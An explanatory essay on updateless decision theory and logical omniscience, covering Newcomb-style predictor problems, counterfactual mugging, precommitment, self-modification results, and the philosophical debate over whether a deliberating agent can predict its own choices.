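# Updateless decision theory without logical omniscience: self-knowledge and precommitment

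## Updateless decision theory and the assumption of logical omniscience

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior. A policy assigns an action to each observation the agent might make, and a prior is the set of probabilities the agent holds before making those observations. Wei Dai proposed the theory in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online discussion forum.

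An agent that follows UDT looks up its observation in its policy and takes the action the policy assigns to that observation. It never picks a new policy in light of the observation, which is why the theory is called "updateless".

Arguments for UDT often concern an idealised agent that has already worked out everything its beliefs imply. Such an agent has no use for promises, contracts or other ways of binding its later self. Real agents, whether people or computer programs, have limited time to think, and they have not finished working out what they themselves will do. This difference raises the questions of whether an agent can know its own future actions, and whether not knowing them can make it worthwhile to commit early to a suboptimal plan.

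### Expected utility and predictors

Decision theorists describe an agent by its probabilities and its utilities. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(x | a) · U(x)

Here a is the action and the sum runs over all outcomes x. A bet with an even chance of 100 units of utility or none has an expected utility of 50. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) explains that rival theories disagree about how to define P(x | a), the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the action. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent treats its action as evidence and picks the action it would be best to learn it had taken. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent considers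 only what the action causes and picks the action with the best effects.

In everyday choices the two theories nearly always recommend the same action. They recommend different actions when the agent faces a predictor, a party whose behaviour depends on its forecast of the agent's choice. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

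An EDT agent treats taking only the opaque box as strong evidence that it contains $1,000,000, so it values that choice at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. It values taking both boxes at 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so it takes only the opaque box. A CDT agent reasons that the opaque box's contents are already fixed and that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. It therefore takes both, and agents like it nearly always get $1,000.

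EDT's advantage disappears if the opaque box becomes transparent too. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) analyses a version in which the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Once the agent can see the million, its choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains, so the EDT agent takes both boxes, as the CDT agent does. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the second box empty, so both kinds of agent average $11,000. If either could bind itself beforehand to leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box, its average would rise to $990,010, and both would accept the chance to do so.

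Five months before Dai's post, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gave a starker example. A perfectly honest predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

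Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying is a loss of $100 with no compensation, ever. Nesov closes off the usual escapes: the game happens only once, and no second copy of the agent in some other branch of the universe collects the prize. CDT and EDT agents both refuse. (There is one exception. An agent might suspect that it is itself the simulation Omega runs in order to make the forecast, and then either theory can lead it to pay.) A UDT agent pays, because paying on tails is part of the policy with the higher value by its prior.

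Many people find that verdict hard to accept, and Nesov himself asked his readers whether giving up $100 for a merely counterfactual benefit counts as winning. One reader replied by imagining a second being that gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would refuse to pay Omega. The reply shows how much UDT's answer depends on the prior, though it does not refute UDT. If the agent thought beforehand that it would meet this second being with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, then paying is the better policy only if 4,950(1 − p) is more than 10,000p, or p is below about 0.33. In Nesov's story Omega actually appears and the second being is only a possibility, so most priors that anyone would defend favour paying.

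### From single actions to whole policies

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) models the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S, perhaps in several places. To choose Y, S considers how the larger program would run if S returned each possible output on input X, then returns the output with the best expected result. Omega presents no special difficulty, because its forecast, like the agent's own behaviour, is a computation whose result depends on what S returns.

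Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If S pays when asked, the agent ends with nothing if the coin lands one way and $10,100 if it lands the other, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the agent ends with $100 either way, so paying is again better by $4,950 on average.

Dai's first version now goes by the name UDT 1.0. In the notation of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, slightly simplified, an agent that observes o acts as follows:

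π(o) = the action a that maximises E(U | π(o) = a)

Here π is the agent's own policy, so "π(o) = a" means "on seeing o, I do a", and E is the expectation under the prior. An EDT agent would also condition on the observation itself. UDT 1.0 does not, and this is the only formal difference between them.

Dai soon found that agents of this kind can fail to coordinate with themselves. Demski and his co-authors illustrate this with an example. An experimenter asks the agent to press a red or green button, then wipes its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. Pressing green both times earns $10, pressing red both times earns $5, and pressing one of each earns nothing. The agent knows these terms throughout. Obviously it should press green twice.

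But UDT 1.0 has the agent choose one response at a time, and when it chooses its response to "this is round two", it has only a probability for its response in round one. Suppose it assigns probability q to having pressed green in round one and treats that as independent of its current choice. Pressing green is then worth 10q dollars and pressing red 5(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is below one third. The same reasoning applies in the other round, so an agent that initially thinks it will probably press red does so in both rounds, and its prior turns out to be right. This failure occurs only if the agent is told which round it is in. Otherwise the program receives the same input in both rounds, so it necessarily gives the same response in both, and it picks green.

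The same thing can happen without any loss of memory. LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, describes an agent that sees a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. A UDT 1.0 agent can end up choosing the $10.

Dai's repair, in 2010, was to have the agent choose everything at once:

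π = the policy f that maximises E(U | π = f)

In this version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses among complete tables of responses. "Green, green" is one table, worth $10, and "red, red" is another, worth $5, so the agent can compare them without guessing about the other round. As McAllister (2011) explains in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent computes the expected utility of every possible table before it looks at any input, and keeps the best one. When it receives an input, it returns the response listed in that table, without calculating expected utility again.

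Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent choosing among policies can always adopt a policy of acting like an agent that responds only to its latest information. An agent that responds only to its latest information cannot always act like one that chooses among policies. Judged by the prior, the best policy is therefore at least as good as anything that case-by-case updating would produce, and in the problems above it is much better.

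The move from UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1 also removes the agent's uncertainty about its own behaviour in other situations, which matters for self-knowledge. A UDT 1.0 agent has to guess at that behaviour, and its guess affects what it does. A UDT 1.1 agent does not have to guess, but only because it has completed a search through every policy it could have.

### Logical omniscience

An agent is logically omniscient if it is certain of every logical and mathematical consequence of what it believes. Such an agent is certain of every theorem, but it can still be ignorant of how a coin will land if its beliefs imply neither heads nor tails.

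The requirement comes straight out of the axioms of probability. They assign probability 1 to every logical truth, and they make the probability of "A or B" the sum of the two separate probabilities whenever A and B cannot both be true. Suppose now that B follows from A. Then B can be true in two mutually exclusive ways: either A is true, or B is true without A. So

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

which cannot be smaller than P(A). An agent certain of A must therefore be certain of B, and the length of the proof that leads from one to the other makes no difference.

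Nobody has computed the digit of pi in decimal place 10^100, and a sensible person asked to bet on it would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth. Yet the definition of pi and arithmetic settle what the digit is. If it is 7, then "the digit is 7" follows from things the person already accepts with certainty, so the axioms require probability 1 for that sentence and 0 for the other nine. Giving each digit one tenth is therefore not permissible for anyone who is certain of arithmetic, even though the probabilities add up to 1. One can also think of probability as a weight spread over possible worlds. The coin lands heads in some of those worlds and tails in others, but pi has the same digits in all of them.

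Nobody meets this standard, even in small matters. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines an offer of £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from elementary facts that most people firmly believe, yet most people would not get the money. Another of his examples is chess. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one of the players has a winning strategy or both can force a draw. Two ideal agents who cared only about winning would know which is true, so they would agree to a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. Being slightly less than certain of the premises does not help either. If a conclusion follows from two beliefs that each have a probability above 0.99, the axioms still require the conclusion to have a probability above 0.98.

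Agents are ordinarily uncertain about facts that follow from what they already know but that they have not yet computed. Philosophers and computer scientists call this logical uncertainty. Dai recognised from the start that it affects real decisions. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* he says that an agent can't be certain what its choices would lead to, "because you're not logically omniscient", and he gives his program a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that assigns probabilities to the possible consequences. He admits that the subroutine is a placeholder and lists the handling of logical uncertainty as an open problem. A later branch of the theory replaces the subroutine with formal proofs about what the program will return. Theorists adopted omniscience as a convenient idealisation because it lets them use ordinary probability theory and leave the placeholder unexamined.

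A logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code, as Dai's program does, is certain of its own policy, meaning what it would do given each observation it might make. What the code returns on a given input is a mathematical fact, like a digit of pi. Anyone could find it by carrying out a definite calculation, provided the program eventually halts. A logically omniscient agent is certain of all such facts.

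An agent cannot avoid this self-knowledge by randomizing. It may decide to toss a coin and act on the result, but, as Topper notes, a deterministic procedure produced the decision to toss, so the agent would know that decision in advance. The agent can also know its policy without knowing the future of the world. It may have no idea whether Omega will ever visit and still be certain that it would pay if Omega did. To know its future actions as well, it would have to know what it is going to see.

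Logical omniscience is hard to reconcile with the UDT formulas. Soares and Fallenstein point out that, given a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic agent in a deterministic world, every action the agent will not take has probability zero, and the rules of probability do not define an expectation conditional on an event of probability zero. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport read "π(o) = a" as a sentence in the agent's own language, which is neither a contradiction nor a tautology so long as the agent does not already know the details of its policy. Taken literally, the ideal agent therefore knows too much to make the comparison that is supposed to guide it. Theorists who reason about ideal UDT agents generally just assume that some account of "what would happen if I did otherwise" is available.

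### Why an ideal agent has no use for precommitment

A precommitment is a step an agent takes now that fixes a later choice. Nesov describes one that would work against Omega, but it requires advance notice of the game, which the agent in the story doesn't get. With notice, the agent could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses Omega's request for $100. Paying would then be cheaper than refusing, even on tails. Omega could see this, so the agent would have secured a gamble with an expected value of $4,950.

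CDT and EDT agents want such contracts because their preferences before the event conflict with their choices after it. Economists and philosophers call this dynamic inconsistency. According to the LessWrong entry, a CDT agent will commit to paying if the offer comes before Omega scans the agent to make the forecast, because the commitment causes a favourable forecast. If the offer comes after the scan but before the toss, the agent declines, because nothing it does can alter the scan. An EDT agent will commit at any point until it learns how the coin fell.

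Threats also give a CDT agent a reason to bind itself in advance. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher with a computer virus that would cost both the researcher and a wealthy trading program at least $150 million, unless the program pays $100 million to have it switched off. The researcher predicts such programs perfectly and releases the virus only when quite sure of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so a CDT program pays. Because it would pay, it becomes a target. It would therefore have spent money beforehand on any mechanism that forced it to refuse.

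A UDT agent compares policies. Paying if blackmailed leads to a loss of $100 million, while refusing leads to no blackmail, so the agent's policy is to refuse, and it needs no mechanism to hold it to that. It also pays Omega without a contract and leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees a full box. The standard claim about UDT and precommitment is that the agent asks, in each situation, what it would have wanted to bind itself to do, and then does it, so binding itself as well would add nothing. Demski and colleagues write more cautiously that "at least intuitively, UDT should have no need for commitments." MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent who acts as it would ideally have precommitted gets exactly the same outcomes as if it had precommitted, without ever having had the opportunity to do so.

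Some theorists treat this as a test that any theory of rational choice should pass. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which sets out a close relative of UDT, argues that the correct theory should endorse its own use. A theory like CDT does not, because its followers have reason to abandon it as soon as they expect to face a predictor. The argument rests on utility rather than on a dislike of self-binding as such. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would plausibly endorse self-binding if it were important for getting more utility in certain scenarios. On their view, the claim that precommitment is useless has to be shown, case by case or by proof.

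Demski, Hsia and Rapoport offer a proof that a UDT 1.1 agent able to rewrite its own code never has a positive reason to do so, though it may be indifferent. The result bears on precommitment because rewriting one's code to force a later action is a very thorough way to precommit. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another policy, which they call its effective version, that produces the same outward behaviour without modifying anything. If the first policy rewrites the agent so that it will later pay Omega, the effective version goes through the same visible motions and later simply pays. The proof assumes that a policy's utility depends only on its effective behaviour. The two policies then have equal expected utility, so a self-modifying policy can never be strictly better than every policy without self-modification.

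The result depends mostly on the middle assumption, which they call policy fairness. It allows a world to penalise agents for walking east, since any agent can walk some other way, but not for being written in C++ or, more generally, for the details of how they think. Some such condition is unavoidable, because an environment could always be set up to penalise any agent that declines to self-modify. For UDT 1.0 they must also assume that the agent never falls into traps like the two buttons. They call their first version of this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and then try to replace it with a weaker one. An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lists logical omniscience among the conditions of the improved theorem.

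The claim that precommitment is redundant thus rests on two assumptions about computing power. One is that the agent can compute the best policy. With only two actions and fifty possible observations, there are 2^50 policies to compare, more than a quadrillion, and Demski and colleagues say that nobody could build a powerful agent that picks all its responses in a single computation. A realistic agent has to do more computation when a situation arises. They take the Vingean principle from earlier work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, which says that a theory of self-trust must allow for an agent that cannot predict its own later choices. What such an agent would have bound itself to do may differ from what it will in fact decide, and it may not be able to tell in advance whether they differ.

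The other assumption is that anyone who needs to predict the agent can compute its policy too. Omega pays out on heads only because it has worked out what the agent would do on tails. Suppose Omega's forecast is right with probability r, whichever policy the agent has. Under the prior, paying is then worth 5,000r − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r), so paying is better only when r is above 0.505. A predictor slightly better than chance is accurate enough, but one that cannot follow the agent's reasoning and has to guess is not. At r = 0.5, paying is worth $2,450 and refusing $2,500. The same predictor might have no trouble reading a signed contract. It would then treat an agent that would pay because of a contract differently from one that would pay because of a long calculation, and policy fairness would no longer hold.

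## Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

Philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s about whether someone can predict a choice while still making it. Isaac Levi summarized the negative answer as "deliberation crowds out prediction". He and Wolfgang Spohn held that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options it is deciding between. In their view, a waiter may think there is a 70% chance that a customer will order red wine, but the customer should not assign a probability to ordering it while still deciding.

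This matters for decision theory because some of its formulas use these numbers. The usual definition of a conditional probability is

P(x | a) = P(x and a) / P(a)

which has no value if P(a) has none. An EDT agent that works out its expected utilities this way needs a probability for each of its own actions. The theory can avoid this by treating conditional probabilities as basic, as Wlodek Rabinowicz notes in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). But he also shows that a missing probability for an action A causes gaps elsewhere. If some event E is more or less likely given A, then

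P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem trusts the predictor to be right 99% of the time and assigns probability 0.6 to the opaque box being full. It must then assign probability (0.6 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01), or about 0.602, to taking only that box. So if the agent can't assign a probability to its own choice, it can't assign one to the box being full either.

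### The betting argument

Spohn and Levi start from an old way of measuring belief. Suppose someone would pay up to 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and would sell the same ticket for 45 cents or more. The person's betting rate for rain is 0.45, and on this view that is also their credence, meaning their subjective probability. Spohn's argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent's credence in something is its betting rate, the ratio of price to prize at which it would as happily buy the bet as sell it.
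2. A bet on the agent's own action gives the agent a new reason to perform that action.
3. Whether such a bet is attractive therefore depends on the net gain, the prize minus the price, and not on the ratio.
4. So the agent has no betting rate for its own action, and hence no credence.

Rabinowicz illustrates this with an agent that prefers action B to action A, but would prefer A if doing it brought a gain of more than 4. If a bet on A costs 10 and pays 15, the agent buys it and does A. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the agent declines it because a gain of 2 is too small, even though the ratio of price to prize is still two thirds.

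Levi's version begins with an agent that strictly prefers a to b. Someone offers it a bet that pays a prize if it does a. The agent has four options, since it can combine either action with taking or refusing the bet. Doing a and taking the bet is at least as good as any other option at any price up to the full prize, so the betting rate for a is 1. If betting rates are credences, the agent is certain that it will do a. Levi adds that if an agent is certain it won't take an option, that option is not available to it. So b is unavailable, and the only available options are those that a rational agent may choose. The principles of rational choice would then never rule out an available option. Levi finds this unacceptable, so he concludes that the agent should not have credences about which action it will choose.

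Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), makes clear that this argument depends on equating credences with betting rates. An agent could have credences of some other kind about its options without contradicting itself. Levi calls these "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, and Spohn agrees that they have no use. On Spohn's account, the agent chooses the option it likes most, whatever its probability.

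### Which premises the critics reject

Rabinowicz rejects the first premise. If the offer of a bet changes how likely an event is, the agent's response to the offer does not reveal what it believed beforehand. He objects that the betting argument would otherwise prevent people from having credences about any of their future actions, because a bet offered today on what someone will do next year also changes their incentives.

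He also describes a deal that would measure the credence without disturbing it. The agent agrees to a price and a prize with no idea whether it will have to buy or sell the bet. The deal gives it no extra reason to perform or avoid the action. An agent that guards against the worst case will accept only if the ratio of price to prize equals its credence. Nobody is likely to meet these conditions in practice, but they show that a credence about one's own action can have some connection to betting.

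Rabinowicz objects to Levi's argument that an agent may be willing to take a bet together with an action but not the bet alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, but will not want to accelerate if there is any doubt about swerving. Levi replies that in his example the combination is itself an option, and the agent is sure to carry out whatever option it chooses. This describes his example fairly, but such a bet reveals the agent's preferences, and it is hard to see how it could also reveal how likely the agent had thought the choice to be.

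James Joyce, a defender of CDT, likewise rejects measuring belief by betting. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that an agent's beliefs about its immediate actions are so closely tied to the causes of those actions that the agent can create its own evidence for them. Someone who concludes "I'll have the red" thereby makes it likely that they will. Joyce grants Spohn that such beliefs do not justify the choice, but he thinks they are still needed to explain how the agent comes to act.

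Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think the two sides disagree mostly about words. Frank Ramsey's 1926 theory defines credences by an agent's choices among bets, and it allows no credence about the choice the agent is now making. But the theory is easy to extend. If the agent carries a digital assistant that keeps probabilities for the agent's actions, and we use those probabilities wherever the agent has none, the combined system has credences about its present choices. Liu and Price also point out that Joyce lets a deliberating agent ignore evidence about what it is likely to do, which is much of what Levi's side wanted.

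### Hájek's case for compatibility

Alan Hájek attacks the thesis most fully in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He starts from the fact that people are uncertain what they will do while they deliberate. Probability is our best theory of uncertainty, so anyone who wants to forbid its use here must give an argument.

The thesis also requires strange changes of belief. Levi allows a diner to assign probability ½ in the morning to ordering red wine that night. But when the diner opens the menu, they must drop that credence, then regain it once they have ordered. The diner has learned nothing that would justify either change, so the thesis breaks the standard rule that people should revise credences only on evidence. It also conflicts with the reflection principle, which says that a person's current credence should equal the credence they expect to have later.

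People also seem to make such judgments while deliberating. The diner can tell that ordering red wine is more likely than ordering red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than ordering a shot of petrol. Someone torn between job offers from two universities becomes more likely to accept one when its dean adds $10,000 to the salary, even if the decision is still weeks away.

Hájek then imagines someone who knows a great deal about an agent's situation, tastes and habits, and has worked out how likely each choice is. If this person discovered that he was the agent, it would be odd for his credences about the choice to disappear. An agent who had no credences about his own choice would also lack credences about other things. For example, a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq might believe that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Without a credence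 about where he will go, he could not have one about whether she will worry.

Hájek then answers the arguments for the thesis. Huw Price argued that a deliberating agent has no evidence about what it will choose. Hájek denies this premise, because the agent knows how it chose in the past and can often notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. Price also argued that the agent's authority over its own actions overrides any prediction. Hájek replies that special authority about a question is a reason to have a credence about it. Jennie Louise considered the argument that to predict oneself is to see oneself as a mere object, while to deliberate is to see oneself as an agent. Hájek rejects the claim about prediction, because onlookers predict people's choices all the time without denying that those people are agents.

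Like Rabinowicz, he rejects the betting arguments because a bet can change the confidence it is meant to measure, but he gives a better example. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, and he pictures himself still awake at 5 a.m., pounding his pillow.

He thinks Levi's argument about empty principles fails at several steps. When two options are tied for best, every available option is permissible and the agent still has a real choice to make. A rational agent need not be certain of its own rationality. An agent can also be certain that it won't do something it is able to do.

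Hájek's most important objection for bounded agents is to the step from "I will choose rationally" to "I know what I will choose". An agent may be sure that it will pick the best option and still need time to work out which one that is. Until then, the worse options remain possible as far as it knows. Levi could reply that an ideally rational agent sees the answer at once. Hájek says that such an agent does not deliberate at all, and cites Robert Stalnaker's remark that deliberation, understood as figuring out what to do, is unnecessary for the "deductively omniscient". So Levi's argument works best for an agent that has no computing left to do and therefore no need to deliberate.

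Finally, Hájek argues that credences about one's own options are useful. Richard Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory includes them. Game theorists use them when they assume, for instance, that all players know the probability of every player's actions, including their own. In Brian Skyrms's model, deliberation consists largely of revising them. The agent starts with a probability for each option, calculates expected utilities, raises the probability of options with higher expected utility than its current mixture, and repeats until it is virtually certain of one.

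Katia Vavova replied in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek had overlooked the most plausible version of the view and the best argument for it. As Vavova words it, the thesis is that a deliberating agent cannot rationally take into account evidence about what it is likely to do. An agent could have a credence about its choice, as Hájek wants, and still be wrong to use it as a reason. Hájek's arguments are strong against a ban on having the credence but weaker against a ban on using it this way.

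### Choices made now and choices made later

Stephen White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, supports the more limited ban with a simple example. Someone wondering whether to get up judges that they will probably stay in bed. The prediction can't be a reason to get up, because it would no longer hold if it persuaded them to. It isn't a reason to stay in bed either, because they can still make it false.

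The case is different for future choices. Levi accepted that an agent may predict its own later choices in the way it predicts other people's. He allowed it to have credences about what it will choose at a second stage if it takes a given option at the first. Ramsey also thought a person could treat a future action as a factual question and ask, "Shall I be able to keep it up?"

Precommitment requires this sort of prediction. An agent deciding whether to sign a contract before it meets Omega must predict what it would later do with the contract and without it. Most of the arguments above concern only the present choice, whether to sign, and not the later choice, whether to pay. Those that appeal to free will would also apply to later choices if they worked, but Spohn and Levi do not rely on them.

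What counts as a later choice depends on how the agent makes decisions. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses its whole policy at once, so its response to Omega is part of the option it is considering, and it has no separate choice to predict. A UDT 1.0 agent chooses one response at a time, so in the button problem it needs a probability for what it does in the other round. An agent that postpones part of its thinking similarly has to predict the result of that thinking.

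### Prediction and responsibility

Some philosophers object even to predicting one's later choices. Berislav Marušić calls it "epistemic evasion" to settle what one will do by looking at evidence when one ought to be deciding. White answers him with an example about Mother's Day.

You would like to call your mother. The best outcome is a friendly call, and you are perfectly able to be friendly. But past calls suggest that you will end up saying something cruel, and that would be worse than sending an email. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose a friendly call is worth 10, an email 4 and a cruel call −20. If p is the probability that you stay friendly, calling is worth

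10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

which is more than 4 only if p is above 0.8. If you think you have an even chance of staying friendly, calling is worth −5 and you should send the email.

On Marušić's view, you are treating your own words as events outside your control. White disagrees, arguing that you are only admitting you cannot settle now what you will say, because you expect to abandon any resolution once your mother asks about your love life. You can admit this and still accept that the cruel words would be your choice and your fault.

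White does think there are limits. His character Pierre has heard a friend's embarrassing secret and knows he is bad at keeping secrets. Since he will probably tell it sooner or later, he tells it now to impress some popular acquaintances. An expected-value calculation might support him, but he is using his weakness as an excuse to get something a loyal friend would have given up. White proposes that a person may settle for second best only for reasons that don't conflict with the best plan. This rule allows settling for second best to spare your mother's feelings, but not to gain popularity by telling a secret. It seems a sensible restriction on excuses, and it still lets people take precautions against their own predictable failures.

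### Foreknowledge and certainty

The question is harder when an agent has learned something about the future from a reliable oracle. Dmitri Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, uses "foreknowledge" only for beliefs that the future event itself causes, such as a belief based on a time traveller's report of what she saw. Knowing from your own plans that you will cook tofu tonight is not foreknowledge in this sense.

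Gallow argues that foreknowledge creates no new problems for CDT. Suppose you can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and the oracle tells you that it will land tails. You should decline. Yet a CDT agent that assumed a 50% chance of heads if it bets would value the bet at ½ × $100 − ½ × $50 = $25 and accept. Gallow answers that the agent should hold fixed whatever its choice does not affect. Betting does not affect the coin, so the agent should expect tails whether or not it bets, and should therefore expect to lose $50 if it bets.

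Some decisions do depend on what the agent predicts about itself. In a well-known example, Death waits in whichever city, Aleppo or Damascus, he predicted the agent would visit. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and treat his predictions, which are almost never wrong, as perfect. For a CDT agent, the value of going to Aleppo is its credence that it will go to Damascus. An agent that is 70% sure it will go to Aleppo values Aleppo at 0.3 and Damascus at 0.7, so it should change its mind. Once it expects to go to Damascus, Aleppo looks better. If a fairy godmother has left cake in the predicted city instead, expecting to visit a city makes that city look better.

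These cases count against Spohn's claim that such credences play no role in decisions, at least for a CDT agent that faces a predictor. Gallow regards this sensitivity as a fault in CDT, but an old one that arises even without an oracle.

In *Prediction and Decision*, a paper for the Aristotelian Society, Pamela Hieronymi (2026) argues that an agent certain of its choice still has a decision to make. Thinking otherwise, she argues, confuses a future that is certain with one that our decisions cannot affect. A person with a 30% chance of developing an incurable genetic disease faces an uncertain future that no decision of theirs will change. Someone who is certain they will accept a job faces an outcome that depends entirely on their decision, which they still have to make.

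Hieronymi's clearest example is a woman whose best friend is confident that she will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend's judgment and believes the prediction, but she hasn't yet decided. As she comes to see the reasons for adopting, her confidence in the prediction can only grow, and she never needs to set it aside in order to decide. Hieronymi says that "whether I will" and "whether to" are different questions, and that different reasons bear on them. Trouble arises when the answers conflict, as when a professor knows he ought to write a review and also knows he never will. If he can't find a way to make himself write it, he should decline the invitation. She calls the conflict a defect of agency, an ordinary weakness of will, but she doesn't think planning around it has to be evasive.

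Derek Baker takes the other side in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*. He accepts that people can know what they will do because they have decided to do it. But he argues that an agent cannot rationally deliberate about what to do if a brain scan, an oracle or some other source besides its own decision has already made it certain what it will do. An omniscient agent would be certain in this way about everything it will ever do, so it could never rationally deliberate. David Hunt had objected that an earlier argument of this kind makes the agent reason like a fatalist, who infers "I could not do otherwise" from "I will do this".

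Hieronymi's example seems to show that Baker's principle is too broad. The woman is certain, yet she has not finished weighing her reasons, and weighing them is how she will come to act. Baker's conclusion is much more plausible for an agent that has no reasons left to weigh. UDT's ideal agent comes close to being such an agent, since it is certain of its own policy without being omniscient about the world.

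### Not knowing one's own mind

Even perfect logic would not guarantee self-knowledge. Yoaav Isaacs and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, point out that people are often unsure of their own credences, their own utilities and which actions are open to them. Nobody can feel the difference, for example, between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. A person who knew all these things and the correct decision theory could work out which actions were rational, but someone unsure of any of them may be unable to.

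They illustrate the problem with Jane, whose credence that it will rain is ½, though she assigns only probability ½ to this fact about herself. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is not ½ and costs her $1 if it is. She values the bet at ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50, so she takes it. But her credence *is* ½, so she is bound to lose. She has made no mistake in logic or arithmetic. She lacks a fact about her own mind that she couldn't learn by proving theorems.

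Isaacs and Levinstein propose that agents should maximise expected utility conditional on their actual credences, utilities and options, whether or not they know them. Under this rule, Jane would refuse the bet. The rule improves her choice without giving her any self-knowledge, which may make it hard for her to follow. A program that can read its own code and memory can follow the rule more easily than Jane, but only if it can find its beliefs and values there.

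### Why an agent may not know what it will do

Suppose a woman expects to choose between two job offers next month. There are at least four reasons she might not know today which one she will take.

- **Unfinished computation.** She has all the figures for both jobs but hasn't compared the pension schemes. The answer follows from what she already knows and she has not worked it out.
- **Poor introspection.** She can't tell how much she would mind moving away from her friends. Her preference may be quite definite, but she has no reliable access to it.
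- **Missing information about the world.** One employer has not yet named a salary. She may know that she would accept anything above $90,000, in which case she knows her policy but not her action.
- **Possibilities she has not conceived of.** One employer will offer to let her work from abroad, and this has never crossed her mind. She is in a worse position than someone who wonders whether that option is available, because her plan contains no response to it at all.

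Logical omniscience would remove only the uncertainty that comes from the agent's unfinished computation. More thinking might also help her notice her feelings or imagine new offers, but it would not tell her the salary.

An agent that has not finished computing its choice cannot always rely on more thinking to predict it, because the prediction can affect the choice. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Amanda Askell considers the claim that a free agent's choice may sometimes be unpredictable even to someone with full information about the agent and its situation. An agent determined to do the opposite of whatever it predicts can never predict itself correctly. In the five-and-ten problem, reasoning about its own output can lead a program to take $5 when it could have had $10.

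## What happens when a program reasons about its own output

A deterministic program's choice is a mathematical fact, so the program can try to work it out before choosing. The philosophers who thought that deliberation excludes prediction argued from bets and reasons. Logic gives more precise results for programs. A program cannot make some forecasts of its own output, and others that it can make lead to bad choices.

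### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A program can read a forecast of whether it will output 0 or 1 and then output the other number. Every forecast such a program reads is false, however powerful the forecaster is. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, and a similar one proves that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt.

A second observer who knows which forecast the contrary program has read can still predict its action every time. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, concludes that a predictor facing a contrary program must either be inaccurate or not reveal its prediction. If an agent instead tends to do as predicted, and more than one prediction would come true once announced, the predictor can control the agent by choosing which to announce.

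An agent can contradict its own forecast even without a rule in its code to do so. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an offer with two options. Option a₀ pays ½ for certain. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this problem, and 0 otherwise. If the agent is certain it will choose a₀, it values a₁ at 1 and chooses a₁. If it is certain it will choose a₁, it values a₁ at 0 and chooses a₀. A logically omniscient deterministic agent would be certain of its choice and correct, so it could not choose the option it values more here. An agent that has not worked out its choice avoids this contradiction. If it assigns probability 0.4 to choosing a₀, it values a₁ at 0.4 and chooses a₀.

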